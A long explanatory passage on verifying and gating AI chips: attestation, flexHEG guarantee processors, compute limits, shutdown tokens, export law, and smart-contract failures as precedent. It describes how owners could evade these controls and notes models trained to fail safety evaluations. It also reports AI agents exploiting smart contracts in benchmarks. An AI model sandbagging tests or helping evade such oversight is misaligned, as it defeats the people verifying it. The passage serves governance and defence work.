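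A distant party can partly measure where a device is. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed signals between a rented B200 and internet probes at known places. No signal can travel faster than light, so a short delay means that the machine is near the probe. The timings placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of the data centre its owner claimed. An owner can add delay but can't remove the delay caused by distance, so a long delay doesn't show where the machine is. An owner can also refuse to answer.

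Reports from declared machines can't rule out undeclared ones. If a company attests 10,000 GPUs but doesn't mention another 2,000, all 10,000 reports can still be accurate.

### From programs to properties

A regulator may want to know whether a company trained a model on an approved dataset, regardless of which program it used. Evidence for a claim like this is called *property attestation*. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such evidence for large AI models, using an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100.

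Suppose the company fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. A program inside the protected virtual machine hashes the original model, the dataset and the settings as it loads them. It then trains the model and hashes the new version. The signed report covers the operation, the verifier's challenge and all these hashes. The regulator can compare the dataset's hash with the approved hash without seeing the data. Another report can link the new model's hash to a test score.

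A large dataset has to stay on disk, where the owner could alter it between the check and the training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, so the system multiplies the hashes, which gives the same result in any order:

`H = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … mod q`

Here `mod q` means the remainder after dividing by a large prime `q`. With hashes of 3, 5 and 7 and a toy prime of 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6. If someone replaces the record whose hash is 5 with one whose hash is 4, the remainder becomes 7. Each hash also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records changes the result.

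The table shows some of the running times with data kept on disk. Both columns include the cost of the protected virtual machine.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% |
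| Single prompt, Llama 3.1 | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% |
| Preparing 1% of a book dataset | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% |

Across the three models tested, the share was at most 2.3% for fine-tuning, 4–11% for a chat session and 46–66% for a single prompt. Most of the extra time for Llama came from hashing its 15 gigabytes, which took about 27 seconds whether the model then answered one prompt or fifty. It would therefore be practical for a service to produce a report for each session but not for each answer.

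These properties describe how inputs and outputs are related, so a genuine report that a model scored 95% on a safety test doesn't show that the test was any good. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave training across many machines to future work, although companies train their largest models that way. They checked their protocol with an automated verification tool, but they exclude physical attacks, which are the obvious option for an owner who wants to cheat.

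### Following a program while it runs

An intruder can take over a program after start-up without changing any of its code. In one known attack on GPUs, an oversized input overwrites a routine's return address, so the GPU jumps to a different routine. Both routines belong to the approved program, so its hash is still correct.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026) detects this by recording the jumps a program makes and comparing them with a map of the permitted ones. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so one entry can record a jump for the whole group. When the researchers reproduced the attack, the forbidden jump appeared in the record. WarpGuard also records which GPU program each part of the main program launches. This could reveal that someone had swapped one legitimate AI model for another, although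 in the prototype a person has to compare the recorded launches with the expected ones.

Recording a program's execution adds far more overhead than measuring the program at start-up. On eight image-processing models, recording only function calls slowed execution by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and recording every block of instructions slowed it by a factor of 15.5 to 120. In other benchmarks, most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so hardware support might reduce the overhead a lot.

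Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a small board of the kind used in robots, and they assume that the board's operating system can be trusted. They designed it to defend against an outsider who attacks the robot through its sensors. But the owner of a data centre controls the operating system and could falsify the record. WarpGuard also doesn't cover code that AI software compiles while running, a common practice in large-scale AI work.

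### Attesting a proof checker

A proof-gated device could avoid much of this difficulty. Its checker can be a short program that rarely changes, so the parties can build it themselves, agree on one expected hash and keep it for years. By contrast, an AI server's expected values change with every update to its firmware, drivers or operating system. If the chip works properly and engineers have also proved that no input can corrupt the checker's memory, as with the xv6 operating system, nobody needs to record the checker's jumps.

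The measurement has to include the rules and starting assumptions as well as the checker. Otherwise an owner could add the assumption that every flight is safe, and the hash would stay the same. A device could also restart with different software between two challenges, so its reports should include a restart count that nobody can lower.

However, a report covers only what runs on the chip. If a drone's owner connects the motors directly to the navigation computer, the checker can keep producing valid reports about a gate that no longer controls anything. The reports are also trustworthy only while the signing key stays secret, and making the checker smaller does not protect the key.

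### Revoking and renewing keys

If a thief extracts one chip's key, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates, while Nvidia answers queries about individual certificates. An attacker might replay an answer from before the revocation, so the results described in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include whether the answer contained the random number sent with the query. The verifier also has to treat a missing answer as a failure, or an attacker could avoid the check by blocking the query.

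A flaw in the built-in software requires new keys on every affected chip. AMD's processors get them through an update, because the signing key is derived from the software's version. The derivation works in one direction only, so a thief with the old key can't calculate the new one. Verifiers then reject reports from older versions. For a flaw that AMD fixed in late 2025, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* sets the minimum security version that verifiers should accept at 29 on one processor family and 28 on two others.

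AMD sometimes releases fixes that show up in attestation reports even for attacks it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such attack, which requires physical access, and lists a fix of this kind. A treaty partner could reject any report that doesn't show the fix.

Renewal fails if an attacker obtains the secret from which the chip derives all its keys. Asad and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Shen and Qin that extracted this secret from AMD's Milan processors using software alone. An attacker with the secret can forge reports for any version, so requiring a newer one doesn't help. An update now blocks the attack's first step, but an owner who already has the secret can keep using it.

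### When a whole class of device is broken

Parties to an agreement would need to agree in advance how to respond to a discovery like this. The gates in honest owners' machines would still work, but the parties could no longer tell those machines from dishonest ones. They could respond by keeping low-risk devices running under inspection and switching off the most dangerous ones.

They would also have to decide which past reports to believe, since a thief might have had the secret for months. If every device had to deposit its reports with the other parties on the day it signed them, the thief could not later forge reports for earlier dates. Reports from the period when the secret might already have been stolen would still need other evidence, such as inspections or electricity records, to support them.

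If the parties had to replace an attestation chip, a second chip from a rival supplier would let them keep verifying the device in the meantime, as long as the two chips, like rival proof checkers, shared no code. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a 2026 flaw in published code for a common type of security chip. The flaw could let an attacker with administrator access falsify attestation keys, and two rival chips that both used this code could fail at the same time.

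Replacing the chips would be slow even with spares in stock. If inspectors could supervise 200 replacements a week, a fleet of 10,000 would take 50 weeks. For most of that time, the agreement would depend on inspections, seals and any evidence the second chip could still provide.

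## Gating AI accelerators

Attestation lets a distant party learn what software an AI chip is running, but the owner can still run something else and decline to report it. Preventing that requires a gate, and the most developed design for one is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for the British research agency ARIA. A *guarantee processor* next to the AI chip checks what the chip does against agreed rules, and a *secure enclosure* around both protects them from tampering.

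The owner could use a flexHEG only to produce evidence, such as a signed certificate that a training run stayed under a limit, or the device could enforce the limit by stopping the run. For evidence, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later, but for enforcement it has to disable the chip before an attacker gets past the rules.

Dalrymple, who had the original idea, wanted the device to enforce internationally agreed rules entirely by itself, so that no authority needed to know where a chip was or who owned it. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this unlikely to work in early versions, because a chip cannot check some of the most important rules and nobody could justify trusting the hardware that much before it has been widely used. They expect occasional inspections, which require a register of chips and owners.

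The guarantee processor can run any program, including a proof checker, so a flexHEG could be a proof-gated device. But most of the checks in the reports involve measuring, counting and comparing.

### Where the guarantee processor sits

The simplest guarantee processor only monitors the AI chip, for example by measuring the power supply or reading the chip's memory through a spare expansion slot, but an attacker could feed it false readings. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour an *interlock*, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. An interlock can block traffic as well as record it, and because it treats the chip as a black box, it is easier to adapt to new models.

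Ideally, the interlock would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices could read it. In Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates for Nvidia's H100, the cost depends heavily on the interlock's position.

| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| Between neighbouring GPUs | 900 | 3% |
| To the wider network | 128 | 0.5% |

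They consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to start. A data-centre operator can replace it without changing the GPU, and Amazon already uses its own cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart. But in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the GPUs also exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. The card would have to monitor that traffic by reading the GPUs' memory, and a skilled attacker might falsify the readings. Blocking the card's traffic would disrupt a training run spread over many racks, but might not stop one that fits inside a single rack.

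### From software to custom silicon

| Change | Resistance to a determined owner | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a trusted execution environment | Weak against skilled physical attack; produces evidence but cannot enforce rules | Fastest |
| New firmware on existing chips | Better, because the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed, but a well-timed voltage fault can defeat the signature check on unprotected chips | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
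| Added hardware, such as a new network card | Depends on the enclosure; easier to detach than a built-in part | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Hardware built into the chip or its circuit board | Best | 3.7–7.9 years |

The last figure combines two estimates. Adding the feature to all the leading designs might take one to four years, and older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, chips without the feature would stay useful until at least August 2030 and possibly until late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030.

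Firmware could be quicker because Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. One group of them has full access to the chip, and some of their security code appears to be formally verified. But only the manufacturer can sign new firmware for them, and outsiders would struggle to confirm how a proprietary chip runs it.

The reports don't give a separate cost for each option. Petrie and Aarne suggest a development programme of $10 million to $100 million, and the tasks they list add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of integrating the parts. Those estimates predate the verified processor designs that AI agents produced in 2026, so the chip and software work might now go faster. For running costs, Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it ($500 million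 on a $10 billion data centre) and 20% with high-level support.

These percentages are limits on what buyers might accept, and nobody has shown that a finished device would stay within them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and use a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% as an illustration. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a prototype that was not meant to be fully secure, costing less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor.

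The enclosure may be the hardest part because it has to keep probes out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or sealing in a loop of coolant that transfers its heat out at the wall.

Repairs also make it hard to keep chips sealed. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 GPUs had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Sealing a whole rack would be easier than sealing each chip, but one fault could force someone to open the rack, and a break-in would expose every chip inside. Spare chips in each enclosure could reduce the need for repairs. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because an owner trying to escape a limit on large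 training runs would have to break into thousands of devices.

### Which rules a device can check

Even a perfect enclosure can protect only rules that the device is able to check. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Rule | Is there a checkable specification? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved programs | Yes: the program's hash is on a signed list | The approved program may be harmful |
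| Link no more than a set number of chips | Yes: only listed devices can decrypt the data | Several small clusters may work together |
| Stay below a total amount of computation | Yes, with rules for data from outside | Earlier results can re-enter as "new" data |
| Pass an evaluation | For the score, but not for what it is supposed to measure | The developer may have trained the model to do badly |
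| Behave harmlessly | No | Nobody can define it precisely enough |

An approved list suits a company that runs the same model for months, but it works much less well for researchers, who change their programs constantly. The hash of a general training program also reveals nothing about the model it will produce.

To limit the number of linked chips, each guarantee processor would share its encryption key only with devices on an approved list. If the list contained 1,000 devices, any other chip would receive data it could not read. The rule must also restrict how fast a cluster can exchange data with the outside world. Otherwise, an owner could join many permitted clusters into one large one.

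Counting computation is more complicated because the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000, which already includes A's operations, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed and replaces an entry only with a higher figure. A's list then contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

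An owner could still stop a run just below the limit, save the model and load it into a new run as "training data". To counter this, the device could refuse outside data unless an auditor had vouched for it or someone had publicly registered its hash long enough ago. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months. An owner could also train several smaller models and combine them. Petrie and colleagues expect this to produce a weaker system than a single large run, and suggest lowering the limit to allow for it.

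These counts are useful only if the AI chip did what its owner declared. The guarantee processor could check this by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked each operation with probability 1/192, someone who falsified 1,000 operations would escape detection only about 0.5% of the time, since `(191/192)^1000 ≈ 0.005`, compared with 99.5% for someone who falsified a single operation. Sampling is therefore effective against cheating on the scale of a training run, but it gives statistical evidence rather than a formal proof.

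For some workloads, the developer could declare every operation in advance, and the device could check the whole plan before starting. Checking in advance comes closest to Tegmark and Omohundro's proof about a program, but it doesn't work for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each piece of text to different parts of the network depending on its content. For those, the device would have to log operations as they happened and stop the run if it found a violation. The logs from 100,000 chips might grow by a gigabyte every second, so the devices would have to share the analysis.

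Evaluations are harder to use. A flexHEG could show that an agreed test ran on a particular model, without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the tester. A rule such as "this model scored below 20% on this test" is precise, unlike "this model cannot help to make a weapon", but a developer could meet the score limit by training the model to fail. Detecting that would mean examining how the developer trained the model, which is very difficult without exposing trade secrets.

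The chip often lacks the information needed to determine whether behaviour is harmless. For example, a search for security flaws in a program may involve the same computation whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### What zero-knowledge proofs of AI cost

A developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof that a declared computation took place, instead of relying on a guarantee processor and therefore on its maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the resources such proofs require and measures six proof systems. The table gives some results from the systems reviewed.

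| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Proving time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a 2,048-token prompt | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| Most of an audit of a trained model on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Running a model, per token | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds |

The systems differ in security and numerical precision, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the last system, from the company Attestable, is about 20 times faster per token than the first and covers a larger model. Its speed is 53 tokens a second, so proving everyday use of a medium-sized model may be close to practical.

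Proofs of training are much further from being practical. Proving a fine-tuning step took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a ten-day job would take about 27 years to prove on the same hardware. The fine-tuning method changes only a small addition to the model, so proving the training of a whole model would be harder.

Memory is another obstacle, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value. In Xia and colleagues' tests, proving one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 gigabytes, too much for a 40-gigabyte GPU, and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. Checking a proof is usually fast, but for this system it took 14–31% as long as producing it.

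Special-purpose chips could help, but there is little evidence that they would. Of the 20 designs that Xia and colleagues examined, researchers had tested only three on a machine-learning model. All three tests used convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, rather than large language models. Most designs speed up one or two cryptographic operations, but Xia and colleagues found that no single operation dominated proving time in every system. In one system, locking the data into a short fingerprint took 18–25% of the proving time, so a chip that did this instantly would speed up proving by at most a third.

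The proofs also apply to a version of the model whose numbers have been rounded to suit the proof system. They can show that the developer ran that version as declared, which would help enforce a list of approved programs, but they don't show that the model is safe.

### Expiry dates, borders and tokens

Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed controls that need no information about the workload. A chip could stop working on a fixed date, outside a permitted area, or when it ran out of signed digital tokens. The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested the tokens.

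A token works better than a remote off switch because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. The owner could block a command to stop, but a chip that needs tokens to run will stop if the issuer sends no new ones. Each token would name the chip and an expiry time, so that nobody could reuse it or pass it on.

Suppose the issuer sends a token every 7 days, and each token lasts 8 days to allow for late delivery. If the issuer decides to shut the chip down just after sending a token, the chip keeps running for 8 days. If the decision comes just before the next token is due, it runs for only one more day. In general:

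`longest delay = token lifetime`

`shortest delay = token lifetime − issue period`

The shortest delay is also how late a token can arrive before an honest owner's chip stops.

| Issue period | Token lifetime | Shutdown delay | Lateness an honest owner can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1–2 hours | 1 hour |
| 7 days | 8 days | 1–8 days | 1 day |
| 90 days | 97 days | 7–97 days | 7 days |

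Hourly tokens would allow a quick response to a dangerous AI, but a two-hour fault at the issuer could shut down every data centre that relied on them. Petrie and Aarne discuss a three-month licence, which is less disruptive but would let an owner ignore new rules until it expired. For a data centre with no internet connection, they suggest delivering frequent licences through a *data diode*, a link that carries data in only one direction.

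The chip also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. If the chip counted only its own operating time, the owner could save up tokens. If each weekly token allowed 168 hours of use and the owner ran the chip half the time for ten weeks, 840 hours would be left over, enough to run it continuously for five weeks after the issuer stopped sending tokens.

An expiry date is like a single token that lasts for the chip's whole life. It is simple, but a chip with a five-year date could run for up to five years after someone decides it should stop. A geographic limit could use timed signals, as in Alpay and Alpay's experiment. A reply within 4 milliseconds would show that the chip is at most 600 kilometres from a trusted station. If the chip stopped whenever it failed this test, the station's operator could disable it by not answering.

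Tokens may be the easiest of these gates to build. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware alone might make existing accelerators require them. But a token is only a signature, so the issuer still has to judge whether the chip's use is safe. The issuer could ask for evidence, such as a record of total computation, before each renewal.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The measures closest to adoption in December 2026 would locate chips. They would not check proofs or control which programs a chip runs.

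The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to reveal when someone has illegally diverted an exported AI chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would qualify, so the law could take effect without adding anything to the chip. Rehman objects that owners could hide evidence before a scheduled visit and argues for random inspections.

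The strictest option would require a GPU to answer location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. In their experiment, Alpay and Alpay located a rented GPU without special access to it, which supports Foster on technical feasibility.

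By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the three measures needed to be included in the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had yet to pass the bill, whose text was due within days.

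Nvidia has also acted on its own, announcing on 30 November that *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

A chip could pass every location check while training a model of any size, for any purpose. Petrie and colleagues point out that location checks require only a chip that can reliably prove its identity, so a manufacturer could comply without adding a guarantee processor or an enclosure. They still hope export rules will create demand for stronger hardware. The most likely improvement is better protection for the chip's identity key, because anyone who extracts that key can answer location signals from somewhere else.

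## Smart contracts as a precedent for agreements enforced by machine

Provable contracts generalise smart contracts, programs that have enforced agreements about real money since the Ethereum blockchain opened in 2015. Gates for AI chips are still mostly designs, so the record of smart contracts is some of the best evidence on what happens when a machine, rather than a court, enforces agreements.

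A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. To use a smart contract, someone signs a request and sends it to the network. One computer runs the contract's program and adds the request to the next batch of ledger entries. The others run the same program on the same data and reject the batch if their results differ from the first computer's, so no single operator can change the outcome.

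Suppose Ana wants to buy a telescope from Ben for 2 ether, Ethereum's currency. They put the money in escrow, using a contract that accepts three requests.

| Request | What the program checks | Change to the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Ana deposits the price | The amount is 2 ether | 2 ether move from Ana to the contract |
| Ana confirms delivery | Ana's key signed the request | 2 ether move from the contract to Ben |
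| Ana asks for a refund | 30 days have passed without a confirmation | 2 ether move from the contract back to Ana |

Ben can't collect early, because he can't produce Ana's signature. But Ana could receive the telescope, withhold her signature and take the refund after 30 days. If the contract paid Ben by default instead, he could send an empty box. The ledger holds no information about the telescope, so the parties need an *oracle*, someone or something that reports outside facts to the contract. A courier could sign a delivery record, for example, but then both parties have to trust the courier.

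### What carries over to a device

Nick Szabo introduced smart contracts in 1997, long before blockchains, as contracts "enforced by physical property (such as hardware or software) instead of by law", as quoted by Omohundro. One of Szabo's examples was a car that returns control to the bank when the borrower stops paying. He recognised that the car must not do this while travelling at 75 miles an hour on a motorway. Provable contracts for drones and laboratory machines are therefore close to the original idea.

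As with blockchain contracts, the rules a device enforces can be public, so each party can examine them before agreeing, and they take effect without anyone's further consent.

A blockchain gets its security mainly from agreement among many computers, which isn't enough to control a physical device. A payment in ether is only a change to the ledger, so the computers carry it out by agreeing on it. But even if a thousand computers agreed that a drone must not take off, its owner could still connect a battery to the motors. The device also needs the gate, enclosure and sensors that earlier sections described, which a blockchain doesn't supply.

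Omohundro also points out that a smart contract has to spell out what happens in every situation, whereas a provable contract only has to state the limits.

### The DAO and Parity

In 2016 thousands of people put ether worth about $150 million into the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Its terms stated that the code took precedence over any description of it. Put simply, the withdrawal code sent a member's money before reducing the member's balance. On Ethereum, sending money to a contract can run that contract's code. In June an attacker used such a contract to request another withdrawal before the balance had changed, and repeated this until about 3.6 million ether had left the fund.

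The code ran as written, but in July most of the Ethereum community adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which members could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic. Formal verification could have exposed the bug, because any attempt to prove that nobody could withdraw more than their balance would have failed.

Hundreds of digital wallets from the company Parity relied on one shared contract for their main functions, and nobody had claimed ownership of it. In November 2017 a user took ownership of the contract and deleted it, which made about 514,000 ether, then worth more than $150 million, unreachable. A proposal to restore access to it failed in a vote the following year.

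The frozen wallets satisfied the rule "no unauthorised person can withdraw", even though their owners couldn't withdraw either. A specification for a machine therefore has to state what must remain possible as well as what must never happen. The DAO theft was reversed by new software that restored the balance, but some harms a machine could cause, such as the release of a virus, can't be undone that way.

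### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Thieves took more than $2.7 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) gives estimates for the third quarter of 2026 from about $1.17 billion to $1.28 billion, because trackers use different data. Then on 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in 20 minutes.

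Faulty contracts account for most attacks but not for most of the money stolen. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* counted 125 contract exploits among 207 incidents in the first half of 2026. Compromised infrastructure and operations accounted for about 15% of incidents but 76% of the value stolen, according to EconoTimes. The pattern continued in November, when eleven wallet breaches caused $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses (Rivas 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, citing the security firm CertiK).

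Binance initially suspected that the attacker had got in through an engineer's laptop and could submit unauthorised withdrawals from there, but it later found other points of entry. A lawyer quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the thieves may never have stolen a key, only hijacked the system that sends withdrawal commands to the vault. The ledger then processed the withdrawals like any others. A proof-gated device is vulnerable in the same way if an attacker takes control of the system that signs its sensor readings or rules.

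About half of the coins stolen from Binance were frozen within a day, because Binance's trading partners blocked some of them and the issuers of certain dollar-linked coins can disable those coins remotely. Smart contracts don't distinguish stolen coins from others in this way. *The $6.3 billion Binance hack* (Roberts, 2026) reports evidence that the thief posted stolen coins as collateral on the lending service Aave and borrowed ether against them.

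### AI systems that find flaws in contracts

Attackers can also study public rules. In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets a contract's code, a simulated copy of the blockchain from before the theft, and 60 minutes to write a working attack. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money.

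The models might have read about the older thefts in training. But Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts that were attacked only after its training data ended. Xiao and colleagues also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One was in a function meant to estimate a user's reward, which actually paid out the reward each time anyone called it. A thief exploited the other flaw four days after the agent found it. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so it barely broke even.

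Two benchmarks from 2026 also cover defence.

| | EVMbench (February) | CyberChainBench (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits | 541 real attacks |
| Finding flaws | 45.6% | 37.5% |
| Exploiting them | 71.0% | 43.7% |
| Repairing them | 41.5% | 23.4% |

The EVMbench exploitation score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). A model released six months earlier scored 33.3%. The other two scores come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* and apply to a first version of the benchmark, which contained 120 smart contract flaws. These figures are rough, because the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found at least four "high severity" flaws in the set that nobody could exploit in practice, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that agents' detection results were unstable.

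The table's CyberChainBench results are for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The exploitation score is the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent obtained, at a cost of $2.39 per case. A repair counted only if it stopped the original attack and still allowed legitimate transactions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs also kept the contract usable.

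According to *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), engineers can repair a deployed smart contract only if its developers built in a way to replace the code. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in the benchmark had one. A checker sealed inside a machine would also be impossible to repair without a built-in way to replace its code.

Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that the groups behind two thefts totalling almost $600 million in April 2026 appear to have used AI to choose targets and design attacks. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) proposes spreading a contract's context across several other contracts, so that its code stays public but is harder for an AI to analyse. This would suit a treaty poorly, because its parties need to understand the rules. Proving that the code has no exploitable flaws would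 protect it without making it harder to understand.

### What formal verification has achieved

The best precedent is Ethereum's deposit contract, which collects the money people pledge when they help run the network. It records deposits in a tree of cryptographic fingerprints with room for about four billion entries. Recalculating the whole tree for every deposit would be too slow, so the contract uses a shortcut that updates only a few dozen values. Daejun Park and colleagues at the company Runtime Verification proved that the shortcut always gives the same result as the full calculation, and that the compiled code implements the shortcut correctly. In the process, they found several critical problems, some caused by the compiler.

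The contract has since received ether worth tens of billions of dollars. It was unusually well suited to proof because it does one job and needs no outside data.

Commercial tools handle more complicated contracts. An engineer using Certora's prover writes a rule such as "no call reduces another user's balance". The tool turns the rule and the compiled contract into a logical formula, then searches for a case that breaks the rule. To keep the search manageable, it usually checks only a limited number of repetitions of each loop, so a result can depend on that limit.

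Verified code has still been involved in serious failures. In the largest, thieves stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 through a compromised signing interface for the wallet software Safe (TRM Labs, *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, 2026).

| Case | What engineers had verified | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notional, 2022 (flaw reported before any theft) | Its lending contracts | Wrong specification: a rule meant to prevent double-counted collateral contained a mistake |
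| Bybit, 2025 | An early version of Safe's wallet contract | Unmodelled component: the web page showed the signers a harmless transaction while they approved a different one |
| Compound, 2020 (about $90 million of collateral seized) | Its lending contracts | False outside data: the price of a dollar-linked coin briefly jumped to $1.30 on one exchange |
| Radiant, 2024 (about $50 million stolen) | The Aave contracts from which Radiant had adapted its own | Captured upgrade keys: malware tricked the key holders into approving malicious code |

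Only the Notional failure concerned the rules that the prover had checked. In the other three, thieves or the market caused the failure through something the proof didn't cover. Better provers would not have helped in those cases, but a proof-gated wallet could have refused some of the transfers, for example by enforcing a provable daily limit on withdrawals.

### Whether prevention can replace liability

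Omohundro worries that nobody will know whose AI did the damage, and some smart contracts already have this problem. Xiao's team couldn't contact the developer of one faulty contract, let alone the thief who stole from it. As a partial remedy, Omohundro discusses having cloud companies, social media sites and drone makers demand a signed record of where an AI model came from. That would make lawsuits possible again, but he would still rather prevent the harm.

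Economists also prefer prevention because a company can't pay more than it owns, even when its identity is known. Suppose a laboratory worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the laboratory's expected loss is at most $10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 million to remove the risk. A legally required gate would work regardless of how much the laboratory could pay in damages.

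Liability has an advantage too, because it covers harms that nobody foresaw. A court can decide after an accident that a company should have been more careful, while a gate blocks only what its specification excludes. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that, for similar reasons, liability and safety regulation often work best together. Omohundro writes that provable contracts must be integrated with the legal system, which is a more modest goal than replacing it. Somebody also has to pay when a gate fails. Binance said it would cover its customers' losses, and the makers of gates would need similar duties or insurance.

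### Whether contracts can eliminate social dilemmas

In a *social dilemma*, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Tegmark and Omohundro write that networks of provable contracts could "completely eliminate" such dilemmas by making participants bear the costs they impose on others. The simplest case supports this claim. Suppose two AI laboratories can each race ahead or wait for better safeguards. They value the outcomes as follows, with laboratory A's value first.

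| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

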